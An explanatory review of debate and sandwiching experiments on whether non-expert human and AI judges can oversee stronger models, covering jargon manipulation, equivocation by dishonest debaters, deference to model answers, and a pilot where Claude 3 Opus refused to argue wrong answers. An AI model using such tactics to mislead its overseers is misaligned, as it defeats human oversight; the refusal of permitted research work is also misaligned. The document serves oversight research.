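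Liu and colleagues chose four stories without serious crimes. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. Colonel Barrow looks suspicious because his clothes have large pockets, but the hostess hung up his coat when he arrived. Fiona Duncan wears pointed heels that dent thick carpet, and those dents are the clue that gives her away. In each story, the researchers matched the culprit with the innocent suspect whom the website's readers found most suspicious:

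| Story | Culprit (readers who voted guilty) | Innocent suspect (readers who voted guilty) | Who the first speaker accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Eddie's mother (1,463) | Eddie (289) | Culprit |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Fiona Duncan (1,040) | Colonel Barrow (913) | Culprit |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Porter 3 (830) | Porter 2 (594) | Innocent suspect |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Tony (1,161) | Casey (190) | Innocent suspect |

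Each debate had six turns, three for each side. Both sides first recounted the case, choosing facts that favoured them but accusing nobody. Next, each side accused its suspect and explained why the evidence supported the accusation. Finally, each side rebutted the other's argument. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

### What the researchers changed

For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones. The four manipulations were jargon, anchoring (returning repeatedly to one early piece of evidence), logical fallacies such as generalizing from a single incident, and extra length. Each manipulation had two versions for each side, which gives the total:

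4 stories × (1 plain + 4 manipulations × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 dialogues

In the jargon versions, one debater restated ordinary evidence in legal, forensic or technical-sounding language without adding facts. For example, the debater might call the dents in the carpet "impression evidence". The opening turns stayed the same, so the jargon appeared only in that debater's accusation and rebuttal. A rule against false statements would not prevent this use of jargon. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it.

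Before showing the manipulated debates to people, the researchers tried them on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched its vote to the manipulated side and none switched the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version.

They then recruited 400 people online, all fluent in English and living in 35 countries. Each person judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if their verdict was correct. The researchers excluded 29 people who read implausibly fast and two who could not say what had happened in the story. Of the 369 people left, 72 judged a plain debate and 297 judged a manipulated one.

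### How far votes moved

Liu and colleagues labelled the first speaker side A and the second side B, and modelled the probability *P* that a judge would choose side A:

logit *P* = α + β*X*

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(*P* / (1 − *P*)). *X* is +1 if side A used the manipulation, −1 if side B used it and 0 if neither did. The constant α represents any general preference for side A, and a positive β means that votes moved towards whichever side used the manipulation.

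Because few readers think in log-odds, the researchers converted the result into a change in probability:

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which converts log-odds into a probability. If judges have no general preference (α = 0) and β = 0.35, side A wins 58.7% of votes when it uses the manipulation and 41.3% when side B uses it. Half the difference, about 8.7 percentage points, is the average gain for the side using the manipulation.

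The actual estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β, which give a shift of 8.6 points:

| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |
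| All four together | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | .002 |

The pooled result is good evidence that presentation affected verdicts in these debates. The jargon result alone is not significant, and its interval includes both a small effect against the side using jargon and a large effect in its favour. The four estimates did not differ detectably (p = .956), but the intervals are so wide that even fairly large differences could have been missed.

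Extra length also differs from jargon because the longer speeches included an additional reason and the facts behind it. A judge who found them more convincing may have been responding sensibly to the evidence. This does not explain the whole pooled effect, since the other three manipulations had an average effect of 7.8 points.

### Votes and accuracy

In the published totals, judges were right about 60% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit used a manipulation, and about 43% of the time when the other side did. Manipulations could therefore help an honest debater about as much as a dishonest one.

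In the plain debates, 37 of the 72 judges (51%) were right, about what guessing would produce. Overall accuracy in the manipulated debates was almost the same, at 52%. Because the judges could barely tell which side was right even in the plain debates, the similar scores don't show that manipulation leaves that ability intact. An experiment on whether jargon makes judges less accurate needs debates that they usually judge correctly when the wording is plain.

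The low accuracy may be related to speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the order was the same in every version of a story, so the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two. The difference may instead have arisen because the quarterback and necklace stories were easier to judge from the debates.

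The website votes give some support to the first-speaker explanation. Readers of the full stories found the culprit nearly as obvious in the trophy story as in the quarterback story, but among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 72% were right about the quarterback story and only 51% about the trophy story. The trophy debates might also have presented the decisive evidence less clearly. Reversing the speaking order in half of them would have helped to test this.

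Speaking order could also affect which side benefits from a manipulation. Side A won 70.8% of votes in the plain debates, 66.9% when it used a manipulation and 49.7% when side B did. Compared with the plain debates, side B thus gained 21 points by using a manipulation, while side A lost four. The published shift of 8.6 points is the average of these two results. Under the model, a manipulation changes the log-odds equally for both sides, so side A should have won only 61% of votes in the plain debates. With 72 judges, the discrepancy could be due to chance, but it leaves it unclear whether the first speaker gains anything from a manipulation.

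### Who noticed

After voting, judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way, meaning that its style or reasoning might have influenced them unfairly. Of the 75 who judged a jargon debate, 37 (49%) reported some bias, the same proportion as in the plain debates, which contained no manipulation. Only 21 of the 75 (28%) correctly named the side that had used jargon. If the 37 had all guessed between the two sides, about 18 or 19 would have been right. Only six judges identified the technical-sounding language as the manipulation.

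Across all four manipulations, 88 of 297 judges (30%) correctly identified the manipulated side. They voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014). Noticing a manipulation may have helped them resist it. But judges were asked about this only after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

The judges who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate as the others (52% versus 51%). Voting against a side because of its style gives the correct verdict only when that side is wrong, which was the case about half the time in this experiment. Judges who said they were familiar with the device in their debate were just as likely as other judges to vote for the side using it.

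Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards the evidence. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 77% of those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of the others. Most of that difference comes from the necklace story, where the dents were the decisive clue. There, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. In the quarterback story, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Judges who relied on physical evidence also still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, so it did not protect them from manipulation.

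### Limits of the design

The experiment was too small to measure the effect of jargon alone. Liu and colleagues planned for 80 judges, five for each of the 16 jargon dialogues, and analysed the verdicts of 75. With a standard error of 5.5 points, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 7.2 points only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 350 judges. The researchers also treated the verdicts as independent, although they came from a few dialogues about four stories. The intervals are therefore a poor guide to how much the effect might vary in other cases.

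Screening the debates with AI models makes the results harder to generalize. If only some jargon sways a judge, keeping the versions that swayed a model will tend to exaggerate the effect of typical jargon. However, the threshold for keeping a version was low. In 12 of the 16 jargon dialogues, only one of the six models changed its vote, and in three others two did. In the remaining dialogue, a version of the trophy debate, all six models chose the innocent suspect, though five had been right about the plain version.

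Models are also imperfect substitutes for people. In *Judge AI* (2026), legally irrelevant sympathy for one party influenced human judges but not AI models. Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate but mostly did not help weaker models. The screening could therefore have discarded jargon that would have swayed people and kept jargon that affected only models. It does resemble one realistic danger, though, because a debater trained against an AI judge would also learn to repeat whatever wins that judge's vote, and people might later read the result.

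The opposing side had no chance to challenge the jargon. When the researchers altered one side, they regenerated its accusation and rebuttal but left the other side's turns unchanged. Even in the plain debates, each rebuttal addressed a prepared summary of the opposing claim rather than the opponent's actual words. An opponent who could respond might have pointed out that "impression evidence" meant only dents in a carpet. Debate is supposed to work through such replies, so the experiment shows how judges respond to unchallenged jargon in a debate format, but not how much a good opponent could reduce the effect.

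### Decorative and necessary jargon

The jargon in these debates was decorative, meaning it restated something in technical-sounding words without adding information the judge needed. Jargon is necessary when it expresses a distinction or a piece of reasoning that the verdict depends on. A writer can replace necessary jargon with a plain explanation, but deleting it or substituting a vague everyday word would weaken the argument.

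To tell decorative jargon from necessary jargon, one can replace the term with ordinary words of about the same length and check whether anything relevant to the verdict has changed. In the necklace debate, "dents" can replace "impression evidence" without loss. In the debate about the heart drug, replacing "did not correct for multiplicity" with "did not check the numbers" would change the criticism, and the new criticism would be false if the researchers had checked their arithmetic. A term that is decorative in one argument can be necessary in another. "Impression evidence", for example, might be necessary in a dispute about which forensic methods a court should accept.

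The puzzles needed no jargon, so a judge could ignore the technical wording without missing anything relevant. Distrusting every technical term would have been a reasonable defence against the manipulation. In the drug debate, the same habit could lead a judge to reject the honest side for mentioning multiplicity, while the dishonest side said in plain English that the drug worked.

A non-expert also can't easily tell which kind of jargon a debater is using, because someone who doesn't know what "multiplicity" means can't judge whether a simpler word would do. Cruz and Lombrozo found that readers tend to assume jargon fills the gaps in a weak explanation, which would make decorative terms look necessary. Liu and colleagues' judges needed only everyday English to follow the case, so the experiment may underestimate how much decorative jargon can mislead people in an unfamiliar field. It could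 instead overestimate the effect if people expect technical language in science and pay less attention to it there.

### A better test

A better experiment would use questions that have known answers but normally require technical terms, such as whether a drug trial supports a given claim. Experts would first mark which terms the argument needs. Researchers could then write three versions of each side's case: one in plain language with the reasoning explained, one with the necessary terms, and one with both necessary and decorative terms. A fourth version could define the necessary terms, to test whether a glossary solves the problem. All versions would need to contain the same claims and evidence, and the researchers would need to control for length, since plain explanations usually take more words.

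Each question would need four pairings: both sides using plain language, only the correct side using jargon, only the incorrect side using jargon, and both using jargon. Liu and colleagues did not test the last pairing, which matters because training would reward both debaters for any style that wins votes. Comparing judges' accuracy when both sides use plain language with their accuracy when both use jargon would show whether judges still do worse with jargon when neither side has an advantage in style.

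Some debates should keep the opponent's turns fixed, and others should let the opponent read the jargon and reply to it. Researchers could also let judges ask about terms. The interactive debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) let judges ask clarifying questions after each round. Every debate should appear in both speaking orders, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which also recorded what judges believed beforehand. Researchers should choose the jargon versions at random from those that experts consider accurate, without first checking which ones sway a model.

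*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an earlier proposal by the same team (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues), would help with the measurements. It recommends recording judges' expertise and the reasons for their verdicts, and it lists jargon density among the features of evidence that researchers could record. Judges should also answer comprehension questions, because researchers cannot tell from votes alone whether jargon confused or impressed them. These questions should come after the verdict, since trying to explain an argument can reduce the appeal of jargon.

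If each person gave one verdict, such an experiment would need nearly 6,000 people to test whether a live opponent halves a shift of 7.2 points. The fraud-testimony study that Braccia describes had more than 1,000 participants, which would be far too few. Asking each person to judge several debates would reduce the number needed, but a term learned in one debate could make the next easier to follow. Researchers could limit this by giving each person debates from different fields. They would also need dozens of questions to find out whether the result holds for more than a few.

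## Sandwiching and debate experiments with non-expert judges

Judges of the detective-story debates had not read the story, but they knew nearly all the words they needed. Other researchers have asked people to judge questions about law, surgery, physics, computer code and new technologies, which are closer to the work that supervisors of AI systems would have to assess. None of these experiments varied the amount of jargon. Their evidence about its effects depends on what the judges lacked compared with an expert.

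Someone judging whether a heart drug works in older men might lack information, skill or vocabulary. They lack information if they haven't seen the trial's results, and skill if they have the results but can't work out how often one group out of twenty would look better by luck. They lack vocabulary if they understand that reasoning but don't know that statisticians call the problem "multiplicity". Quoting the trial report supplies missing information and a glossary helps with unfamiliar terms, but neither teaches a judge to reason about luck.

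### Sandwiching and deferring to the model

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues carried out an early version of Cotra's 2021 sandwiching proposal. They used one set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and another about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. On both sets, people who could talk to a language model did better than people working alone and better than the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information.

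The story questions created an information gap, while the factual ones could involve any of the three gaps. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 399 attempts at the factual questions and proposed that people may answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest, without evaluating arguments. This would be a simpler explanation for their success than conversation with the model helping them past unfamiliar language. People who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one, and accuracy was highest among people who had sent none. These results fit the proposed explanation, but they do not show that talking to the model did any harm, because harder questions may prompt longer conversations.

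On a quiz of 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 30 of the answers and guesses the other 70 would score about 48. A model that is right 70% of the time, whatever the question, would score about 70. If the person accepts the model's answers to the 70 unfamiliar questions, the pair would score about 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79, more than either would score alone, even though the person has not checked any arguments. If a better model scores 90 and knows everything the person knows, the pair would also score 90, so the person would add nothing to the score.

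Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions after talking to a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who had only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who had first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, not detectably different from the model's score. According to the longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong.

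The main experiment gave 106 freelancers in the UK much more time. Over several weeks, each of them worked through 48 questions in four steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each of the two answers was right.
2. They read an answer by the OpenAI model GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model.
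3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the matter online, without using AI.
4. They gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly, so a participant who accepted every answer would also have scored 75%. Participants without the research questions averaged 74%, and those with them averaged 73%. Someone who caught a few errors and wrongly rejected as many correct answers would also score 75%, so these averages don't show that participants simply accepted the model's answers. Participants moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, but on average, their research made them more confident in its answer even when it was wrong.

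Many participants treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One who had found a legal question hard to understand wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Experts who reviewed the research questions attached to the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These participants lacked information, skill and vocabulary. Twenty minutes with a search engine is enough to look up most unfamiliar terms, so definitions alone would probably not have closed the gap. But the overall scores combine four subjects and cannot show how much of the difficulty came from language.

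Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any new method with open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. In ordinary consultancy, where half the assigned answers are wrong, a judge who always defers to the model scores 50%. If GPT-4 chose its own answers, the same judge would score 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

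### From hidden stories to physics

The best-known debate experiments deliberately created an information gap. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a short story in ordinary English, while judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Both teams found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive increased accuracy further. The advantage shrinks when judges can see the text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that part of the benefit came from finding the relevant passages.

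*Writeup* describes a harder experiment that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried in 2019. People playing the part of advanced AI systems debated tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team chose physics partly because the problems use concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

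Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore focused each round on one disputed claim and limited each side's argument to 250 characters. This made it harder to change the subject, but the debaters could not define their concepts precisely in so little space.

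One debate concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. Suppose that the iceberg weighs 9 kilograms, so that it displaces 9 litres, and that the bubble is below the waterline:

| | Displaced by ice | Displaced by air | Total |
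|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air escapes | 7 litres | 2 litres | 9 litres |
| After the air escapes | 9 litres | 0 litres | 9 litres |

The ice alone displaces more water than before, but the total stays the same and nothing spills. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the opponent can claim to have meant the ice, and if asked why the water would spill, the opponent can go back to talking about the iceberg as a whole. Barnes and colleagues found that pointing out the switch did not reliably persuade judges. A glossary entry for "displacement" would not have solved the problem, because the opponent was also changing the meaning of "the iceberg", a term every judge knew.

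The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to anything said since, and can quote its answer to the judge. Here the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater can reply that a larger displacement by the ice does not make the water spill. If the copy says it includes the air, the claim that displacement increases is false. In the theoretical version of debate, cross-examination expands the class of questions an honest debater can win from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long solutions. It also seemed to help in several practical examples. Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team had to devise rules that approximated cross-examination.

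By the end of 2020, the researchers had found a problem that cross-examination did not solve. An expert can often justify an answer briefly by using concepts that took years to learn. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that an argument that avoids those concepts and uses only steps a layperson can check may be far longer. A dishonest debater can then present an equally long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knows that the argument's conclusion is wrong but cannot find the faulty step, so both arguments look equally sound to the judge.

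Two of the honest physics arguments already had about 30 steps each, even with less than half of the reasoning written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 steps, and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 98% per step, it falls to 55%. Replacing an expert's terms with plain reasoning can therefore make every step easier to check and still leave the judge unsure of the conclusion.

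The team was looking for ways to make debate fail and had given up on statistical comparisons. Their work shows how unfamiliar concepts can cause an honest debater to lose, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University wanted to test judges who lacked an expert's general understanding, rather than just access to a text. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with five judges who could not program. Every question showed a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output was correct. AI models defended the outputs in debates and consultancies, and judges could question the models and use a search engine.

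In the first pilot, with fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, with harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies. The samples were too small to compare the two protocols. The judges' success in consultancy worried the researchers, because they wanted to imitate an AI system that could exploit a non-expert's ignorance and these models could not do that.

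One function counted how many sentences in a text begin with the word "I". For the text "Hello world" the correct answer is 0, but an AI consultant had to defend the answer 1. The consultant appealed to an "abstract evaluative condition" and a metaphorical analysis of how sentences begin. The judge took this as a sign that the model had no evidence. The decorative jargon failed because the judge could see that "Hello world" starts with an H. Another judge reported working through a calculation step by step without help, so the easier questions did not always require programming skill.

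The researchers dropped this version of the project because they could not get persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced these refusals, but the model defending the correct answer then made more mistakes. In their postmortem, the researchers suggest deliberately training models to mislead, so that future experiments have a capable dishonest debater. They do not treat the pilots as evidence against debate.

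Judges in the pilots also had difficulty looking things up. They averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 searches per session, depending on the pilot and the protocol, and the searches were mostly poor. In several cases, a judge searched for only a variable's name, which the programmer makes up, as if it were part of Python. A glossary or search engine is less useful to people who can't tell which words have an established meaning.

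Looking up the right term can also mislead non-expert judges. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a function with inputs called "x" and "base". The function looks like it converts a number to another base, which would make 8 in base 3 come out as 22. But it subtracts the base where a conversion would divide by it, so it returns 222. A judge who learned what "base" means would have had a reason to choose the wrong answer. Only tracing the code, which takes programming skill, would have corrected the mistake.

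### Unfamiliar science in 100-word turns

Carro and colleagues tested judges on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things), controlled nuclear fusion and exascale computing. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged a single debate or consultancy and was not allowed to look anything up.

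Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not developed aircraft that fly faster than sound. The false general statement made a false specific statement more plausible. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that the United States only researched them in the 1970s, when in fact it banned supersonic passenger flights.

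The researchers wanted about half the participants in each experiment to hold the correct general belief. When a sample was uneven, they used a script to remove randomly chosen people from the larger group. This let them see whether debate corrected wrong beliefs and whether it damaged right ones. It also means that the starting accuracy depends on the balance of the sample and does not measure what the public knows. The balance was close for debate, but less so for consultancy:

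| Protocol | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points (p = .028), while consultancy made no significant difference. Yet judges' average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

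An accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 answers) is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The significance test compares judges' answers before and after the debate, so it does not show that their final accuracy was above chance. Judges started below 50%, so a debate that confused them all into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The final scores for debate and consultancy also differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

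There is better evidence that the debates did more than confuse people. Of the 38 judges who were right at the start, 34 kept their answer, while 19 of the 54 who were wrong changed theirs. If everyone had guessed, about half of each group would have switched. Carro and colleagues also showed debates to 232 other people before they took part in group discussions. With them included, about 190 of 324 people (59%) answered correctly, which is unlikely to be chance. Before the debates, 48% had been right.

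Combining verdicts helped somewhat. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards did not improve on their individual verdicts.

Most of these judges probably lacked information more than vocabulary, since many of the statements explained their own terms. For example, the general statement about exascale computing defined it as a billion billion calculations per second. The debates were mostly about whether something had happened. In the published sample debate, one debater says that the supersonic airliner Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other insists that no reliable supersonic airliner existed. Experts had not checked the statements, and the researchers describe the task as structurally simple.

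In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used a more familiar subject, Covid-19. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, to judge claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% over 448 consultancies. After debates, these judges scored higher than Carro and colleagues' judges, perhaps because they already knew much of the vocabulary. But they could also question the debaters, who cited sources, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

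### Can an opponent undo jargon?

Debate seems able to counter jargon, because if one side hides a weak argument behind a technical term, the other can say in plain words what the term means. This works only if the opponent notices the term, has room to explain it and can get the judge to believe the explanation. The detective-story experiment could not test this remedy, because the opponent never replied to the jargon.

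Debaters may find it hard to notice which terms a judge won't understand. Carro and colleagues' debaters were copies of one model, as debaters in such experiments often are, so they had the same vocabulary. If one copy uses a term without explaining it, the other may not identify it as jargon either. People who know a subject are poor at telling which parts outsiders find hard, and the models in Panigrahi and August's study adjusted their jargon unreliably even when the prompt specified the reader. Training a debater to win also rewards it for explaining a term that loses it votes, but not for explaining one that confuses the judge without favouring either side.

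An opponent can also be confident that a technical argument is wrong without being able to answer it. Elizabeth Barnes once played both sides in a physics debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side still could not identify the flaw in the Bernoulli argument. Defining the principle for the judge would have made the wrong argument easier to follow and might have made it more convincing.

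Length limits favour the debater who uses jargon. A debater can say "prior" in one word, but a plain definition takes about 15. Under a 100-word limit, five such terms take up five words, while an opponent who explained them would use 75 and have little room left to argue their own case. Under a limit of 250 characters, or roughly 40 words, the opponent could define two terms and say little else. Longer turns would ease this problem but take more of the judge's time. Another option is to put definitions in a shared glossary that does not count towards either side's limit.

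Even a clear definition helps only if the judge believes it. One of Carro and colleagues' true statements is that the machine Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022. The false alternative is that it was the first public petascale computer. A petascale machine performs a million billion calculations per second, a thousandth as many as an exascale one. If the two debaters defined "petascale" differently, a judge who didn't know the word and couldn't look it up would have to choose between their definitions, just as with their original claims.

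Cross-examination would catch a debater who changed a definition halfway through, but not one who used the same false definition from the start. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* raises the concern that a dishonest model could take this strategy further and invent a consistent set of false rules for Python. Only an outside source could expose those rules, so the judges' poor use of the search engine was discouraging. A reader of the postmortem suggested that judges ask both models what to search for.

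Definitions that both debaters accept are safer. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, which implies that anything both debaters agree on is true. Under that assumption, the debaters could agree on a glossary beforehand, and the judge would need an outside source only for disputed terms. The assumption fails if both debaters share a misconception, as copies of one model easily might.

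### Checking a critique or taking it as testimony

Even when an opponent gives a plain explanation, the judge has to either check it or treat it as testimony and decide how far to trust the speaker. Elasky and colleagues found that this difference was associated with whether debate helped AI judges.

In their experiments, a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and the judge always saw the whole problem.

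The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. For each type of verdict, F1 is 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of those verdicts that are correct and *R* is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. The researchers also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

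| Stronger and weaker model | Problems | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

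Debate helped the three judges that kept checking after a critic had spoken. The other two checked less often, tended to summarize the critic's opinion, and gained nothing. Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This gives little support to the idea that a longer debate will gradually correct a judge's misunderstandings.

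It is less certain that checking caused the gains. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could give little help even to a judge who checked. With only five pairs, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

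A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and found that debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. For the larger Qwen pair, recall (the share of solutions that the judge classified correctly) fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when it was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of this drop. But the researchers suspect that judges were often accepting the critic's opinion without checking the solution, even though the prompt told them to verify it themselves. Elasky and Nakasako had seen a related weakness in earlier experiments, where debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible.

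These judges were models and presumably knew the technical vocabulary, but some lacked the skill to check a critique or did not try. A person may have the skill and still be unable to check a critique because of its wording. For the function that counts sentences beginning with "I", a critic could tell a non-programmer that the answer is 0 because "the predicate is false for the sole element of the split". That is correct, but someone who doesn't know the terms has to take the critic's word for it. If the critic instead says that the text contains one sentence and that it starts with "Hello", the judge can check this by reading the text.

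## What readers gain and lose from plain-language versions

Judges who can't follow an expert's wording could instead read a plain version written by a person or an AI model. A good plain version should help them understand more of the argument. But it may make them overconfident, and it may omit or change something the verdict depends on.

### How much more readers understand

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) ran a randomized experiment on how plain-language versions affect comprehension. They used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite 31 short texts in plain language. The texts came from six fields and included medical research articles, contracts, English literature and news about robotics. None of the 4,563 participants read texts from a field they had studied.

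Participants saw the originals, the rewrites or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions about each text. Only some could look back at the text while answering. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the rewrites, so readers could lose marks if a rewrite dropped a relevant fact.

Among people who could look back, the average score rose from 44.3% with the originals to 48.2% with the rewrites (the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.6 to 6.3 points). Each question had five options, so someone who only guessed would score 20% on average. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 30% of the answers with the originals and 35% with the rewrites. The gain was also about four points for people who could not look back.

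Most of the benefit came from the medical research articles, where scores rose by 14.6 points. The gains were 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. These figures and the overall average imply that scores for biology and literature did not rise and may have fallen by about two points, which could be due to chance.

Readers' impressions improved more consistently than their scores. On five-point scales, the rewrites raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 points and their ratings of the task's ease by 0.33. Confidence rose even for biology and literature. Guidroz and colleagues therefore warn that confidence is a poor substitute for a test of comprehension.

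The rewrite helped readers most, by 38 points, on a question about a disease that combines emphysema with scarring of the lungs. The original contained phrases such as "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", while the rewrite explained that emphysema damages the air sacs. But the rewrite also changed "a lack of specific treatment options" to "limited treatment options", which could lead a patient to conclude wrongly that doctors have a few treatments designed for this disease.

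The participants were taking a paid survey and had little reason to care about the material, which probably lowered their scores with both versions. A judge who wants to reach the right verdict would presumably read more carefully, and a rewrite might help that judge either more or less than it helped the participants. The questions also tested what people had learned from each text, not whether they could tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

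Smaller studies also found better comprehension. In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, 166 lay readers understood psychology findings more accurately from plain-language summaries than from scientific abstracts. The science communication blog SciCommBites describes a study in which people who read AI-written summaries of research scored higher on quizzes and gave more accurate explanations. They also rated the scientists as more trustworthy, though slightly less intelligent.

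### The easiness effect

As Goldman observed, novices may understand a statement without being able to check it. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, tested whether simple texts make people overlook this limitation.

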